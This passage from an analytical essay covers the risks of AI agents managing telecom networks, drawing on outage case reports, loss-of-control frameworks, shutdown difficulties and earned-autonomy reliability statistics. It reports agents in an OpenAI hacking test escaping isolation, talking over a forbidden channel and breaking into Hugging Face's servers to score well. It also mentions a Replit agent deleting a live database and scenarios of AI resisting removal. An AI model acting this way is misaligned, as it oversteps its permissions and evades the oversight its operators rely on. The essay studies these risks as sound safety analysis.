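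The timing of so many failures in one week is weak evidence that they shared a cause, though a shared cause remains possible. Some experts thought there must be one. T.J. Marlin, who runs a security company, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence was "statistically improbable". TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* cites an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan that ranked the week's outages as probably the worst since August 2013. But some week in any 13 years has to be the worst, and people looked for a pattern only after they had noticed this one.

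There was reason to be sceptical of the official statements too. Four days after the ground stop, Duffy said the root cause still wasn't clear, although officials had already offered several explanations. Organisations also have an interest in how the public assigns blame. L3Harris would rather blame incompatible equipment than its technician, just as Amazon would rather blame access settings than Kiro. Until someone publishes logs or an independent review, an early denial that AI was involved deserves about as much trust as an early claim that it was.

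### What case reports can and cannot establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. The Rogers outage of July 2022 showed that a national operator with redundant equipment can lose its whole core and its management network at once. Case reports are also the best evidence of how one fault leads to another, as when Facebook's DNS sites withdrew their own announcements. Researchers who build test networks tend to leave out such connections because they don't know about them.

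The detail in a report depends on who wrote it. The Rogers review is independent, but it relies mainly on the company's answers, and the published version omits many technical details. Rogers never produced a comprehensive root cause analysis, although it had done so for an earlier outage in April 2021. Facebook never disclosed the exact bug in its audit tool. Another operator could copy the general remedies from these reports but might not be able to tell whether its own systems have the same fault.

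Failure reports alone can't be used to estimate how often failures occur, because that also requires a count of the times nothing went wrong. In the FAA case, the estimated rate depends heavily on which installations are counted. L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), which suggests a failure rate well below one in a thousand. But the company also told lawmakers that it had installed 400 of the upgraded routers and that only 69 were operating. Another of those 69, in Texas, had also malfunctioned, which makes the rate two in 69, or about 3%. The right figure depends on which installations were comparable, and investigators are still trying to determine that.

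The public cases aren't a fair sample either. An outage that affects 12 million people can't stay secret, but a bad change that an engineer reverses in a minute rarely leads to a published report. Small failures by agents are even easier to miss. The public learned about the Replit incident because Lemkin publicized it, and about the Kiro incident because employees talked to a newspaper. Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. If that is true, other companies have probably had similar incidents that nobody outside has heard of. The number of agents that did the same kind of work without trouble is also unknown.

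Hindsight also distorts the evidence by making the precaution that was missing look obvious. Investigators now know that a route limit was missing when the Rogers network went down, and that its absence caused the outage. Beforehand, the limit was one of many possible precautions, and engineers had no simple way to tell which one they would need.

Case reports also can't show whether people would have done better or worse than an AI. People deleted the filter at Rogers and forced the installation in Arkansas. An AI agent might have refused both changes, or made them faster and on more routers. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To test that, the company would have to count the changes that agents and engineers each made to comparable systems with comparable permissions, then compare how often those changes caused damage and how long the damage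 took to repair.

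## How a network failure could become a catastrophe, and the case against

None of these failures became a catastrophe, in the sense of killing large numbers of people or doing a society lasting damage. Even Rogers, which lost its whole network, had restored service about a day later. For a network failure to become catastrophic, five things would probably have to be true:

- **Dependence:** vital services, such as emergency calls, hospitals and payments, rely on the network.
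- **Reach:** the AI can change much of the network.
- **A shared fault:** the same problem strikes many places at once.
- **Lost time:** people can't retake control before the harm is done.
- **Failed recovery:** repairs don't work, or they come too late.

Essential services already largely depend on networks. The Rogers outage blocked emergency calls, and one faulty installation in Arkansas halted nearly all departing flights in the United States. AI systems still mostly lack reach into these networks because operators have automated configuration changes less than other work, though most operators aim for Level 4 or above by 2030.

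A fault shared by several networks raises the odds of a catastrophe most. Suppose a country has three operators, each with a 1% chance in any year of losing its network for a day. If their failures are unrelated, all three fail in the same year about once in a million years, and on the same day far less often. If instead all three use the same AI model, and one in ten of each operator's failures comes from a flaw that disables all three networks together, the country loses every network at once about once in 1,000 years.

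Nobody has shown that copies of a model fail this uniformly. In NetConfArena, changing details such as names and addresses often changed how well a model performed a task, so copies on different networks might well fail at different times. A bad update from a shared supplier could affect all the copies more directly.

Engineers at Rogers took 14 hours to find the cause of their outage, so diagnosis alone can take a long time. The claim that recovery could fail altogether has the least support. Such a failure is easiest to imagine when two services that depend on each other go down together. For example, crews repairing the power supply need phones, and phone masts need electricity once their batteries run out.

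These conditions can also make one another more likely. Rogers gave its staff SIM cards from competing networks, which would have been useless if the same fault had disabled the competitors.

### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, sort possible failures by how much harm they do and how hard it is to stop. They distinguish three degrees:

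- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience, but people can contain it fairly easily.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

They set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. The Replit agent that deleted a live database caused far less damage than that.

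To arrive at these degrees, the researchers reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four policy definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough to put a cost on, of which eight were bounded and four ended in human extinction. Two of the bounded scenarios concerned critical infrastructure. In one, an AI locks administrators out of vital systems, and hospitals and ports slow drastically. People eventually take the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. A catastrophe that began in a telecom network would most likely be bounded too.

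The scheme is poorly suited to judging network failures because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, which they meant to measure separately. Their graph therefore doesn't separate a brief, very damaging outage from a smaller fault that nobody can remove. The scenarios are also ones that writers have imagined, and the researchers don't estimate how likely any of them is.

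Their practical advice doesn't depend on those estimates. Experts disagree about which AI capabilities would lead to loss of control, so the advice is to act on three things that people can already set: the deployment context (the task and where the AI does it), affordances (the means the AI has to affect the world, such as a connection to a router), and permissions (what it may do with those means).

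Backbone routing would count as a high-stakes context, because a failure can do severe harm, the system is complex, and people have little time to respond. An operator following this advice would first ask whether the AI needs a connection to the management network. If it did, the operator would allow only the commands the task requires and check what else could fail if the AI misused them.

Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will last. They expect commercial and strategic pressure to widen them, and think future systems might persuade people to grant more access. Society would then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has enough access and ability to cause loss of control and only a trigger is missing. The trigger could be misalignment, where the AI pursues something its operators didn't intend, or an ordinary malfunction. They argue that most paths from this state eventually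 end in loss of control, because nobody can rule out malfunctions.

How soon "eventually" comes depends on the yearly chance of losing control. If that chance is a constant 1%, the chance of losing control within a century is 63%. If it is a constant 0.01%, the chance within a century is about 1%. The argument gives a good reason to keep the yearly chance low, but it doesn't show what that chance would be.

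### Three routes to a catastrophe

An AI could start such a failure by making a mistake, by coming under an attacker's control, or by pursuing an unintended goal. All three routes require dependence and reach, but they would meet the other conditions differently.

| Condition | Honest mistake | Capture by an attacker | Unintended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared fault | Needs a common model, supplier or update | The attacker can choose to strike many operators | Needs copies of the AI to behave alike or work together |
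| Lost time | Needs the fault to delay or cut off engineers | The attacker can cut engineers off on purpose | The AI may avoid monitoring if that helps it reach the goal |
| Failed recovery | Needs damage that a rollback can't repair | The attacker can destroy backups and return after repairs | The AI may undo repairs that get in its way |

The evidence is strongest for unintentional mistakes. In network tests, AI agents regularly broke working services, and at AWS, conventional automation caused a failure that it couldn't repair. Suppose a flaw in a popular router's software makes healthy links report errors. Three operators' AIs all treat those links as failing and move traffic to the others. The remaining links become overloaded, and emergency calls start to fail across the country.

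An AI that has only made a mistake has no reason to resist being fixed. Engineers can switch it off and restore the previous night's configuration, unless the fault has also cut off their access. A mistake could plausibly cause a national outage lasting a day or two, but the outage would become a catastrophe only with more bad luck.

An attacker depends less on luck, because they could wait for a storm, strike several operators together and disable the backups first. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, warn that attackers could hijack agents to reach connected systems or carry out automated attacks at scale. A supplier whose AI runs ten networks would be a more attractive target than any one operator.

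Attackers already use AI. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes Russian malware, discovered in 2025, that used a language model to generate commands for spying and stealing data during an attack. Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) reports that in September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described state-backed and criminal hackers who used groups of agents to automate attacks. These cases show attackers using AI as a tool, but they are much weaker evidence that someone could capture an AI that runs a telecom network. Spies and thieves also usually need the network to keep working, though a country at war might not.

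### The Hugging Face intrusion

Until recently, the evidence that an AI might pursue an unintended goal across other people's systems came mostly from theory and small tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws, and had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The agents got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them from the internet.

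The agents were trying to do well on the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they looked for solutions on outside services after getting stuck. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader required more, so they kept going for no gain. Some noted in their written reasoning that the intrusion was probably unauthorised. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

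OpenAI took a long time to understand what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents begin to communicate through a channel they weren't supposed to use |
| Late May | An internal team sees some of this activity and some forbidden internet access |
| July 5 | OpenAI responds to a related security incident, but the people in charge don't know how significant the earlier activity was |
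| July 11 | Agents gain access to Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has found the intrusion itself, announces it |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after its agents had broken into another company's servers and three days after that company announced the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

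This is strong evidence that agents can cross set boundaries without being told to, and that the company running them can fail to notice for days. Agents that were meant to work separately also cooperated, which makes a shared fault easier to imagine. But the models were working on a hacking test with weakened safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary network agent would behave this way. The agents reached some private data and credentials, but both companies regained control and no vital service failed.

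The impossible tasks are probably the closest parallel to a network. Suppose an operator tells its AI to keep delay on payment traffic under 50 milliseconds, and then a digger cuts the northern link. If no permitted change can meet the target, an AI that never gives up might try forbidden ones. The operator could reduce this danger by letting the AI report that a target is out of reach and not counting that report as a failure.

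### Amodei's forecast

The incident led Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to worry that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a large set of hijacked computers under one controller). He wrote this in an essay of September 12, 2026, quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be bounded loss of control on the scale used by Stix and colleagues.

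This forecast of what agents could do covers March to September 2027. Amodei accepted that the July incident did minimal economic damage, but argued that more capable agents with similar misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He wants AI development to slow so that safety work can catch up. His proposals include giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

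Several security specialists told Sabin that the forecast goes too far. Numa Dhamani of iVerify said taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and expensive because it comprises so many different networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute pointed out that an AI botnet needs computing power to run its models, whereas an ordinary botnet costs little to maintain. Companies that sell access to models can monitor suspicious users and cut them off. Attackers can avoid that by using open models, but they still have to pay for the computing power. Greg Notch of Expel complained that such predictions skip the steps between the idea and reality.

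Other specialists thought agents could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. That is more plausible than a takeover of the entire internet, and it would be enough to cause a shared fault.

### Why people may be unable to unplug it

If an AI starts to do damage, the obvious response is to switch it off. Sourbut's essay *Can’t we just unplug it?*, based on a discussion with officials at the British foreign ministry, lists six properties that can make this difficult. A network AI could have any of them:

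- **Rapidity:** it does the damage before anyone can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** people don't notice its growing influence or the harm it is doing.
- **Robustness:** it has backup copies, so switching off one machine doesn't stop it.
- **Dependence:** people need the service it runs, so stopping it causes harm too.
- **Defence:** it acts against attempts to stop it, or deters them.
- **Expansionism:** it copies itself or spreads to more systems, which makes all the other problems worse.

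One of these can be enough, and most don't require an AI with bad intentions. For example, engineers add backup copies because a network needs to keep working when a machine fails, but those copies also make the AI harder to stop.

Sourbut expects economic and emotional dependence to cause trouble first, and gives telecoms as an example of a service that society can't easily do without. Suppose an AI makes 600 changes an hour and the operator no longer employs enough engineers to replace it. Managers may hesitate to use a working off-switch because congestion would start to build up immediately. China Mobile could face the same choice if its agents went wrong, because they have taken over so much work from people.

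Dependence also makes it harder to agree on who should decide whether to shut the AI down. A regulator might want to stop an AI that seems dangerous, while hospitals want the network to stay up. Sourbut argues from analogies with banks, pandemics and computer viruses, so the essay is more useful for learning what to look for than for judging how likely it is. Its most useful remedy for a network is to plan in advance how to limit the harm from a shutdown.

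### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, meaning agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. Their main argument is that people can write rules only for situations they think of, while such an agent can keep creating new actions that the rules don't cover. Actions that are safe one at a time can also combine to cause harm, and the agent might create a process that overrides a safeguard. All four researchers worked at Hugging Face, and two of them later wrote the 2026 paper on how agents push people out of the loop.

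Their definition of "fully autonomous" differs from the telecom industry's. An agent that adjusts antennas all night from a fixed menu runs without approval, but it doesn't meet their definition because it can't invent new kinds of action. An agent that may run any script it writes on a backbone router does meet it, even if the operator calls the agent semi-autonomous. They therefore object mainly to open-ended permissions, and an operator could accept their objection and still automate a great deal.

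"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" recommends semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, and reports no clear benefit from full autonomy. The claim about benefits seems too strong, since the paper's own analysis finds that more autonomy can make an accurate agent more efficient and helpful. The analysis is based on earlier research, news and product marketing, and didn't measure how much harm agents cause at each level of autonomy.

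They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked the report against other warning systems and found it was wrong. This is a good argument for keeping people involved, but the people who caught the error had independent information. If they had seen only an approval prompt from the faulty computer, they might have believed it. An engineer who can check an AI's diagnosis only on the AI's own dashboard lacks that independent information.

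### The case for autonomy

Operators have repaired large outages many times, which is a reason to doubt that a network failure would become a catastrophe. Rogers, Facebook and AWS all recovered within about a day, even though engineers at the first two had lost their normal access. This is good evidence that an honest mistake is unlikely to become permanent. It is weaker evidence about an attacker or a misaligned AI, because nothing in those cases was deliberately undoing the repairs. The engineers also knew how to run their networks without an AI, which engineers may no longer know after years of automation.

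Engineers can also unplug routers by hand, which no software can prevent, so an AI can't hold a network forever if people can get to its hardware. But reaching every site takes time. If an operator has 2,000 sites and 100 repair crews, and each visit takes two hours including travel, each crew would need 40 hours of work to cover its share. Unplugging the routers also leaves customers without service until someone loads a safe configuration.

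The variety of networks also offers protection. Operators use different equipment, designs and policies, so an attack or mistake that disables one network may not affect another. This makes the takeover that Amodei described much harder. Variety offers less protection against the failure of a supplier that many operators share, and operators would lose some of that variety if they all bought the same AI.

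A more uncomfortable objection to keeping people in charge is that they cause many failures themselves, as they did at Rogers and in Arkansas. If an AI made fewer mistakes, keeping it under supervision would mean accepting outages it could have prevented, including some that block emergency calls.

Whether that favours autonomy depends on the rare disasters. Suppose engineers cause ten outages a year, and customers lose a million hours of service in each. An AI causes only four such outages a year, but also has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster in which customers lose a billion hours. Customers would then lose an average of 10 million hours a year with the engineers and 14 million with the AI. If the chance of disaster were 0.1%, they would lose only 5 million with the AI. Nobody has measured that chance for an AI running a live network, and it is too small to estimate from a few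 years without a disaster.

The argument from speed is strongest for attacks, since one that takes seconds will be over before an engineer has read the alert. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for AI defences that watch constantly and fix weaknesses before attackers can use them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI similarly concluded that safeguards have to work at the speed of the agents. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that defensive AI can't close the gap in time, but even if so, slower defences would presumably do worse.

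This argument supports giving an AI some powers but not all. Stopping a fast attack mainly requires blocking a connection, isolating a machine or suspending a login, and people can usually reverse those actions later. It doesn't require permission to rewrite backbone routing policy. Even these narrow powers carry some risk, as Facebook found when an automatic safeguard withdrew the routes to all its DNS sites at once. An attacker who can fake the signs of an intrusion might trick a defensive AI into cutting off the northern link.

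## Conditions for moving to the next stage, and what a clean record proves

An operator that gives an AI some powers but not others needs a rule for when the AI may have more. In the most popular approach, earned autonomy, the AI starts under close supervision and the operator relaxes approval requirements as the AI proves reliable. Many AI developers, researchers and governments now prefer this to fixing an agent's autonomy at the start. They generally also want oversight to depend on how risky and reversible each action is, so an agent might be allowed to restart home routers long before it may edit backbone routing policy.

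### How an AI would earn promotion

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a working system of staged control in Microsoft's cloud network, with five levels. At the first level, an agent only suggests actions. At the second, it acts with prior approval, and at the third, its actions are reviewed afterwards. At the fourth, it acts alone on approved kinds of incident, and at the fifth, it can also refine its own procedures.

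To move to the next stage, an agent must meet thresholds on five measures for a minimum period: how often it resolves incidents correctly, how quickly it does so, how often it acts wrongly or unnecessarily, how often its changes trigger a rollback, and how often people override it. A low override rate is as ambiguous as a high approval rate, since people may not be reading the proposals.

Agents can move down too. If an agent fails too often on one kind of incident, it automatically drops a level for that kind. If failures rise everywhere, the whole system can go back to only giving advice.

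A capable agent doesn't have to move to the next stage. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil rate each agent twice. Its capability sets the highest level of autonomy it could have. Reviewers then check whether the risk at that level is acceptable and, if it isn't, lower the level until it is. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

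The company holds both of its example systems one level below their capability. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair could corrupt data that other systems use, so a person approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The examples show that a company can apply the scheme, but not how many accidents it prevents.

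Both companies benefit from automation and also decide how much of it to allow. Feng and colleagues propose an outside check called an autonomy certificate, which states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer submits the agent along with an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent won't exceed that level. A third party, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, then runs its own tests. In one suggested test, the agent starts without help and gets more help each round until it reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needed determines its level. The developer has to renew the certificate if the agent gets a new tool or moves to a new environment.

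A certificate like this would show an operator how much an agent involves people in its work, but not whether that work is good. An agent can ask for approval every time it should and still propose a faulty routing policy.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* is more specific about networks. It sets out what an operator should have in place at each of four levels:

| Level | What the AI may do | Checks | Rollout and rollback duties |
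|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only assistant | Search, summarise and suggest queries | It must cite its sources | None, but it keeps a record of what it consulted |
| Analyst | Run diagnostic queries as well | It must cite tool output, and stop and hand over when unsure | A report that includes the explanations it rejected |
| Planner with limited power to act | Draft changes and apply approved kinds | Separate software checks each change against policy and required network behaviour | Staged rollout, a rollback plan, a signed record and a period of observation |
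| Closed loop | Act continuously within a narrow range | Continuous monitoring and periodic audits | Automatic rollback and a signed log of every action |

The survey calls this a proposed template, and nobody has validated the full sequence of stages. It also found that the evidence gets weaker as agents gain the power to make changes, so the duties are heaviest where operators have the least experience.

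For individual changes, it proposes a simple score:

risk = *a* × reach + *b* × novelty + *c* × (1 − test coverage)

The operator chooses the weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Suppose they are all 1 and each factor runs from 0 to 1. Moving a little traffic to the southern link might score 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. A first edit to the routes the northern router announces might score 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. If the operator requires approval for scores above 1, the AI may make the first change alone but not the second. The novelty term could have helped at Rogers, where an algorithm lowered a dangerous change's risk rating because earlier, different changes had succeeded.

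### What 3,000 clean changes prove

All these schemes need some way to turn a record into a decision. Suppose that each change has the same chance *p* of failing, whatever happened to the others. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the chance of at least one failure in *n* trials as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of a clean record is therefore (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

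(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound because, if the true failure rate were higher, *n* clean changes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time.

Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes a day, and its first 3,000, about seven hours of work, cause no failures. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is then about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which would mean 10 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 changes are too few to show it.

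If the operator can accept only one failure a year, the AI may fail once in 3.65 million changes. To bound the rate at that level, the operator needs three times as many clean changes, or about 11 million, which takes three years. A faster AI wouldn't shorten the wait, because it would need a lower failure rate per change to fail only once a year, and bounding that lower rate would take more clean changes. If one change fails during the trial, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the wait grows to nearly five years.

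The same rule applies to Microsoft's results. *From Reactive to Autonomous* (Malik, 2026), a companion paper, reports that autonomous actions caused no serious incidents on a network of more than 12 million devices. It doesn't report the number of actions, so we can't calculate a failure rate per action. But the main phase of autonomous operation lasted six months, and a clean record of that length is compatible with up to six serious incidents a year. The agents also went from handling 12 kinds of incident to 47 in that time, so their record on many of those kinds is shorter than six months.

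For incidents that the agents resolved alone, the average repair time fell from 10.2 hours to five minutes. Malik, who works on the network, complains that organisations set an impossibly high bar for AI because they fixate on the worst it might do instead of its expected results. His complaint is fair when mistakes do little harm, but not when a failure could cut off a city.

The 3/*n* rule also gives too low an upper bound when changes resemble each other. If the 3,000 changes were 60 batches of 50 near-identical edits, they are closer to 60 trials, and the upper bound is 5%. A record also covers only the conditions that occurred while the AI was building it. If the AI always fails in a kind of storm that occurs on one day a year, it still has a 75% chance of getting through its first three months without a failure.

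### What human reviewers do to the record

In supervised operation, the record reflects the reviewers as well as the AI. If reviewers stop a share *h* of the bad proposals, the remaining 1 − *h* get through. Removing the reviewers therefore multiplies the rate of bad changes on the network by

1/(1 − *h*)

If reviewers stop 90% of bad proposals, removing them multiplies the failure rate by 10. A clean record of 3,000 reviewed changes then leaves open a failure rate as high as 1% once the AI acts alone, or 100 failures a day at 10,000 changes a day. If reviewers stop only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, removing them multiplies the failure rate by 1.16, and the upper bound is about 12 failures a day.

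Better reviewers make a clean record weaker evidence that the AI is reliable, because they stop more of its bad proposals. Careful review is still worthwhile because it prevents harm during the trial, but the operator should judge the AI on everything it proposed, including the proposals that reviewers refused. Suppose reviewers refuse 18 bad proposals out of 3,000, and they catch about 90% of planted errors in a test. The AI then probably made about 20 bad proposals, a rate of 0.67%, even if nothing has visibly gone wrong on the network. This estimate will be too low if the AI's real errors are harder to spot than the planted ones.

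While people still made the decisions at Microsoft, 94% of the AI's recommendations were accurate, according to Malik. A 6% error rate would be too high for an unprotected network that makes thousands of changes a day, so much of the good safety record since then must be due to other safeguards, such as checks before each action and automatic rollback.

### Why longer testing is slow to help

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should conclude from a period without failures. If the program has run cleanly for a time *t*₀, they calculate the chance that it will run cleanly for a further time *t* as

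*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

After three clean years, the chance of a clean fourth year is 3/4, but the chance of another three clean years is only 1/2. Any stronger conclusion requires evidence beyond the clean record. For example, a tester who runs a program for 1,000 hours and wants to show that it will typically last a million hours essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns. In tests of a command and control system reported by Littlewood and Strigini, the expected time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. This is because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

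A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so, strictly, the count of clean changes should restart after each repair. It should also restart when the operator replaces the AI model, and few operators would keep the same model for three years just to complete a record.

For the most demanding uses, testing a system long enough to show that it is reliable enough is impractical. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion during a 10-hour mission. With ten copies running at once, testers would expect to wait about 114,000 years for a single failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but states that it can hardly demonstrate reliability this high. Most network changes need far less reliability, but an operator that wants to rule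 out a national outage for decades would have a similar problem on a smaller scale.

### Simulation, pooled records, proofs and rollbacks

Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time can work for systems that receive inputs slowly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that gets one input a day could meet their one-in-a-billion target after about 1.3 years of testing, but a system that gets ten inputs a second would need more than a million years.

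Network changes are slow enough for simulation to help. An operator that runs 1,000 simulated networks, each trying one change a minute, would complete 11 million changes in about eight days. But Littlewood and Strigini say that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and in 1993 they knew of no way to work out a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. If the simulation has the wrong policies for neighbouring networks, the operator learns nothing from 11 million clean changes about the route leaks that the real policies would allow.

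Operators could also pool their records. If 100 of them used the same agent at 10,000 changes a day each, they would reach 11 million changes in 11 days. The pooled record counts as evidence about another network only if that network is similar enough, and there is no accepted measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini do a related calculation for methods of developing software. If a method has succeeded in all *n* of its past uses, and there is no other evidence about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). By that formula, an agent that has worked well on ten networks has an 11/12 chance (about 92%) of working well on the eleventh.

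Pooling operators' records is probably still the best way to discover rare errors, provided operators report their failures to one another. But it works only once many operators have given control to the same agent, which also exposes all of them to its flaws.

Formal checks don't rely on counting. A program can prove, for example, that a proposed configuration never sends traffic in a loop, or that every router can still reach the emergency call centre. Littlewood and Strigini objected that proofs can contain errors, and that they apply to a description of a system rather than the system itself. Modern proof-checking software has largely dealt with the first problem, but the second remains. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* warns that even a sound check guarantees nothing about parts of the network that the model omits, or about a network that has changed since the data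 was collected. A proof about the final configuration also doesn't cover disruption while routers are still switching to it.

Making changes reversible seems the most useful of these replies, because it reduces the harm from failures instead of trying to prove that they won't happen. Suppose an AI causes 10 failures a day, and automatic rollback undoes 99% of them before they do serious harm. One serious failure still gets through every ten days, or about 36 a year. The failures that rollback can't undo are likely to include the worst ones, such as a crashed core router.

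Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone depends on the action and how hard it is to reverse, not on who authorised it. For example, an engineer's approval doesn't make a route leak any easier to repair. So when an operator decides what an AI may do alone, the difficulty of undoing each action should probably count for more than the length of the AI's record.

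An agent with a clean record, good results in simulation and formally checked changes deserves more trust than one with only a clean record. But Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence raised confidence only modestly, not by the several orders of magnitude that the most critical systems need.

### Safeguards for each stage

No record of practical length can rule out rare disasters, so an operator also needs safeguards that work when the AI fails. The table below combines the ladder's duties with lessons from the outages described earlier.

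| Safeguard | Supervised operation | Semi-autonomous operation | Fully autonomous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The AI reads the network and drafts changes | The AI applies a fixed list of actions to named routers | The list still applies, and the AI can't edit it |
| Staged rollout | An engineer approves each step | The AI changes one router, then waits | Separate software enforces the steps and waits |
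| Automatic rollback | A timer in the router, which an engineer stops | The timer, plus reversal if service gets worse | The same, triggered by monitoring that the AI doesn't control |
| Out-of-band access | Engineers test it regularly | Engineers test it with the main network unavailable | The same, and the AI's login can't reach it |
| Practised manual operation | Engineers write some changes themselves | Engineers run part of the network by hand in some shifts | Engineers hold drills with the AI switched off |
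| A way back | Engineers can do the work without the AI | The operator has tested a return to approvals | The operator has kept enough staff to return to approvals |

Smith and Palin (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, turn several of these safeguards into exact rules for an agent that manages one router or similar device. They work for the networking company Arrcus and wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft has expired and is not a standard, but it is unusually concrete:

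- The agent may never touch the interfaces that engineers use for management, or change routing policies.
- It changes one thing at a time, and by default makes no more than five changes an hour.
- It saves the previous state before each change. If new measurements show no improvement, it restores that state and alerts a person.
- It takes no action while routers are recalculating their paths after a disturbance.
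- If it can't reach a person, it only monitors.
- It can't change its own rules or limits, even if the AI model recommends doing so.

Under these rules, the AI could never edit routing policy on the northern link by itself, however good its record. It could still adjust the weight a router assigns to a link, which can also move traffic. This division seems sensible because policy edits can affect other companies' networks.

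The limit of five changes an hour applies to one agent on one device, so 1,000 agents could still make 5,000 changes an hour. An operator would also need a cap for the whole network. The rule about reaching a person would have stopped an agent from making repairs during the Rogers outage, when staff lost their phones and internet connections. Stopping is probably right when nobody can correct the agent's mistakes, but it makes rollback timers inside the routers more important.

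Staged rollout has a similar gap. It can stop a bad edit at 10 of an operator's 1,000 routers if monitoring catches it by then, but a bad edit on even one router can disrupt other companies' traffic, as happened in Cloudflare's route leak. For changes that can spread this way, the operator also needs fixed filters on what each router may announce.

### Testing the way back

Most plans for earned autonomy cover promotion in more detail than demotion. Zheng and colleagues allow a company to lower an agent's autonomy without reassessing its capability, and Microsoft's system lowers it automatically. Both are good designs, but lowering an agent's autonomy also returns work to people.

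Suppose an AI makes 10,000 changes a day and the engineers on duty can review 500. If the operator goes back to supervised operation after a failure, 9,500 changes a day will go unmade. Many of these, such as small adjustments that save energy, may not matter, but others may be keeping links from filling up. Unless the operator has already worked out which changes matter, its engineers will have to do so during an emergency.

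An operator could test whether it can switch off its AI, as AWS could with its faulty DNS automation, by returning one region to supervised operation for a day every month. This would show how many of the AI's changes are urgent and how many engineers the work requires. It would also give the engineers the regular practice that Bainbridge recommended.

It is best to start these tests before promotion, while engineers still know how to do the work. If a test shows that the operator can't return to the lower stage without congestion or delays, the operator shouldn't move up, because it would be relying on the AI never to need demotion, which a clean record can't prove.

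### What the law and official guidance require

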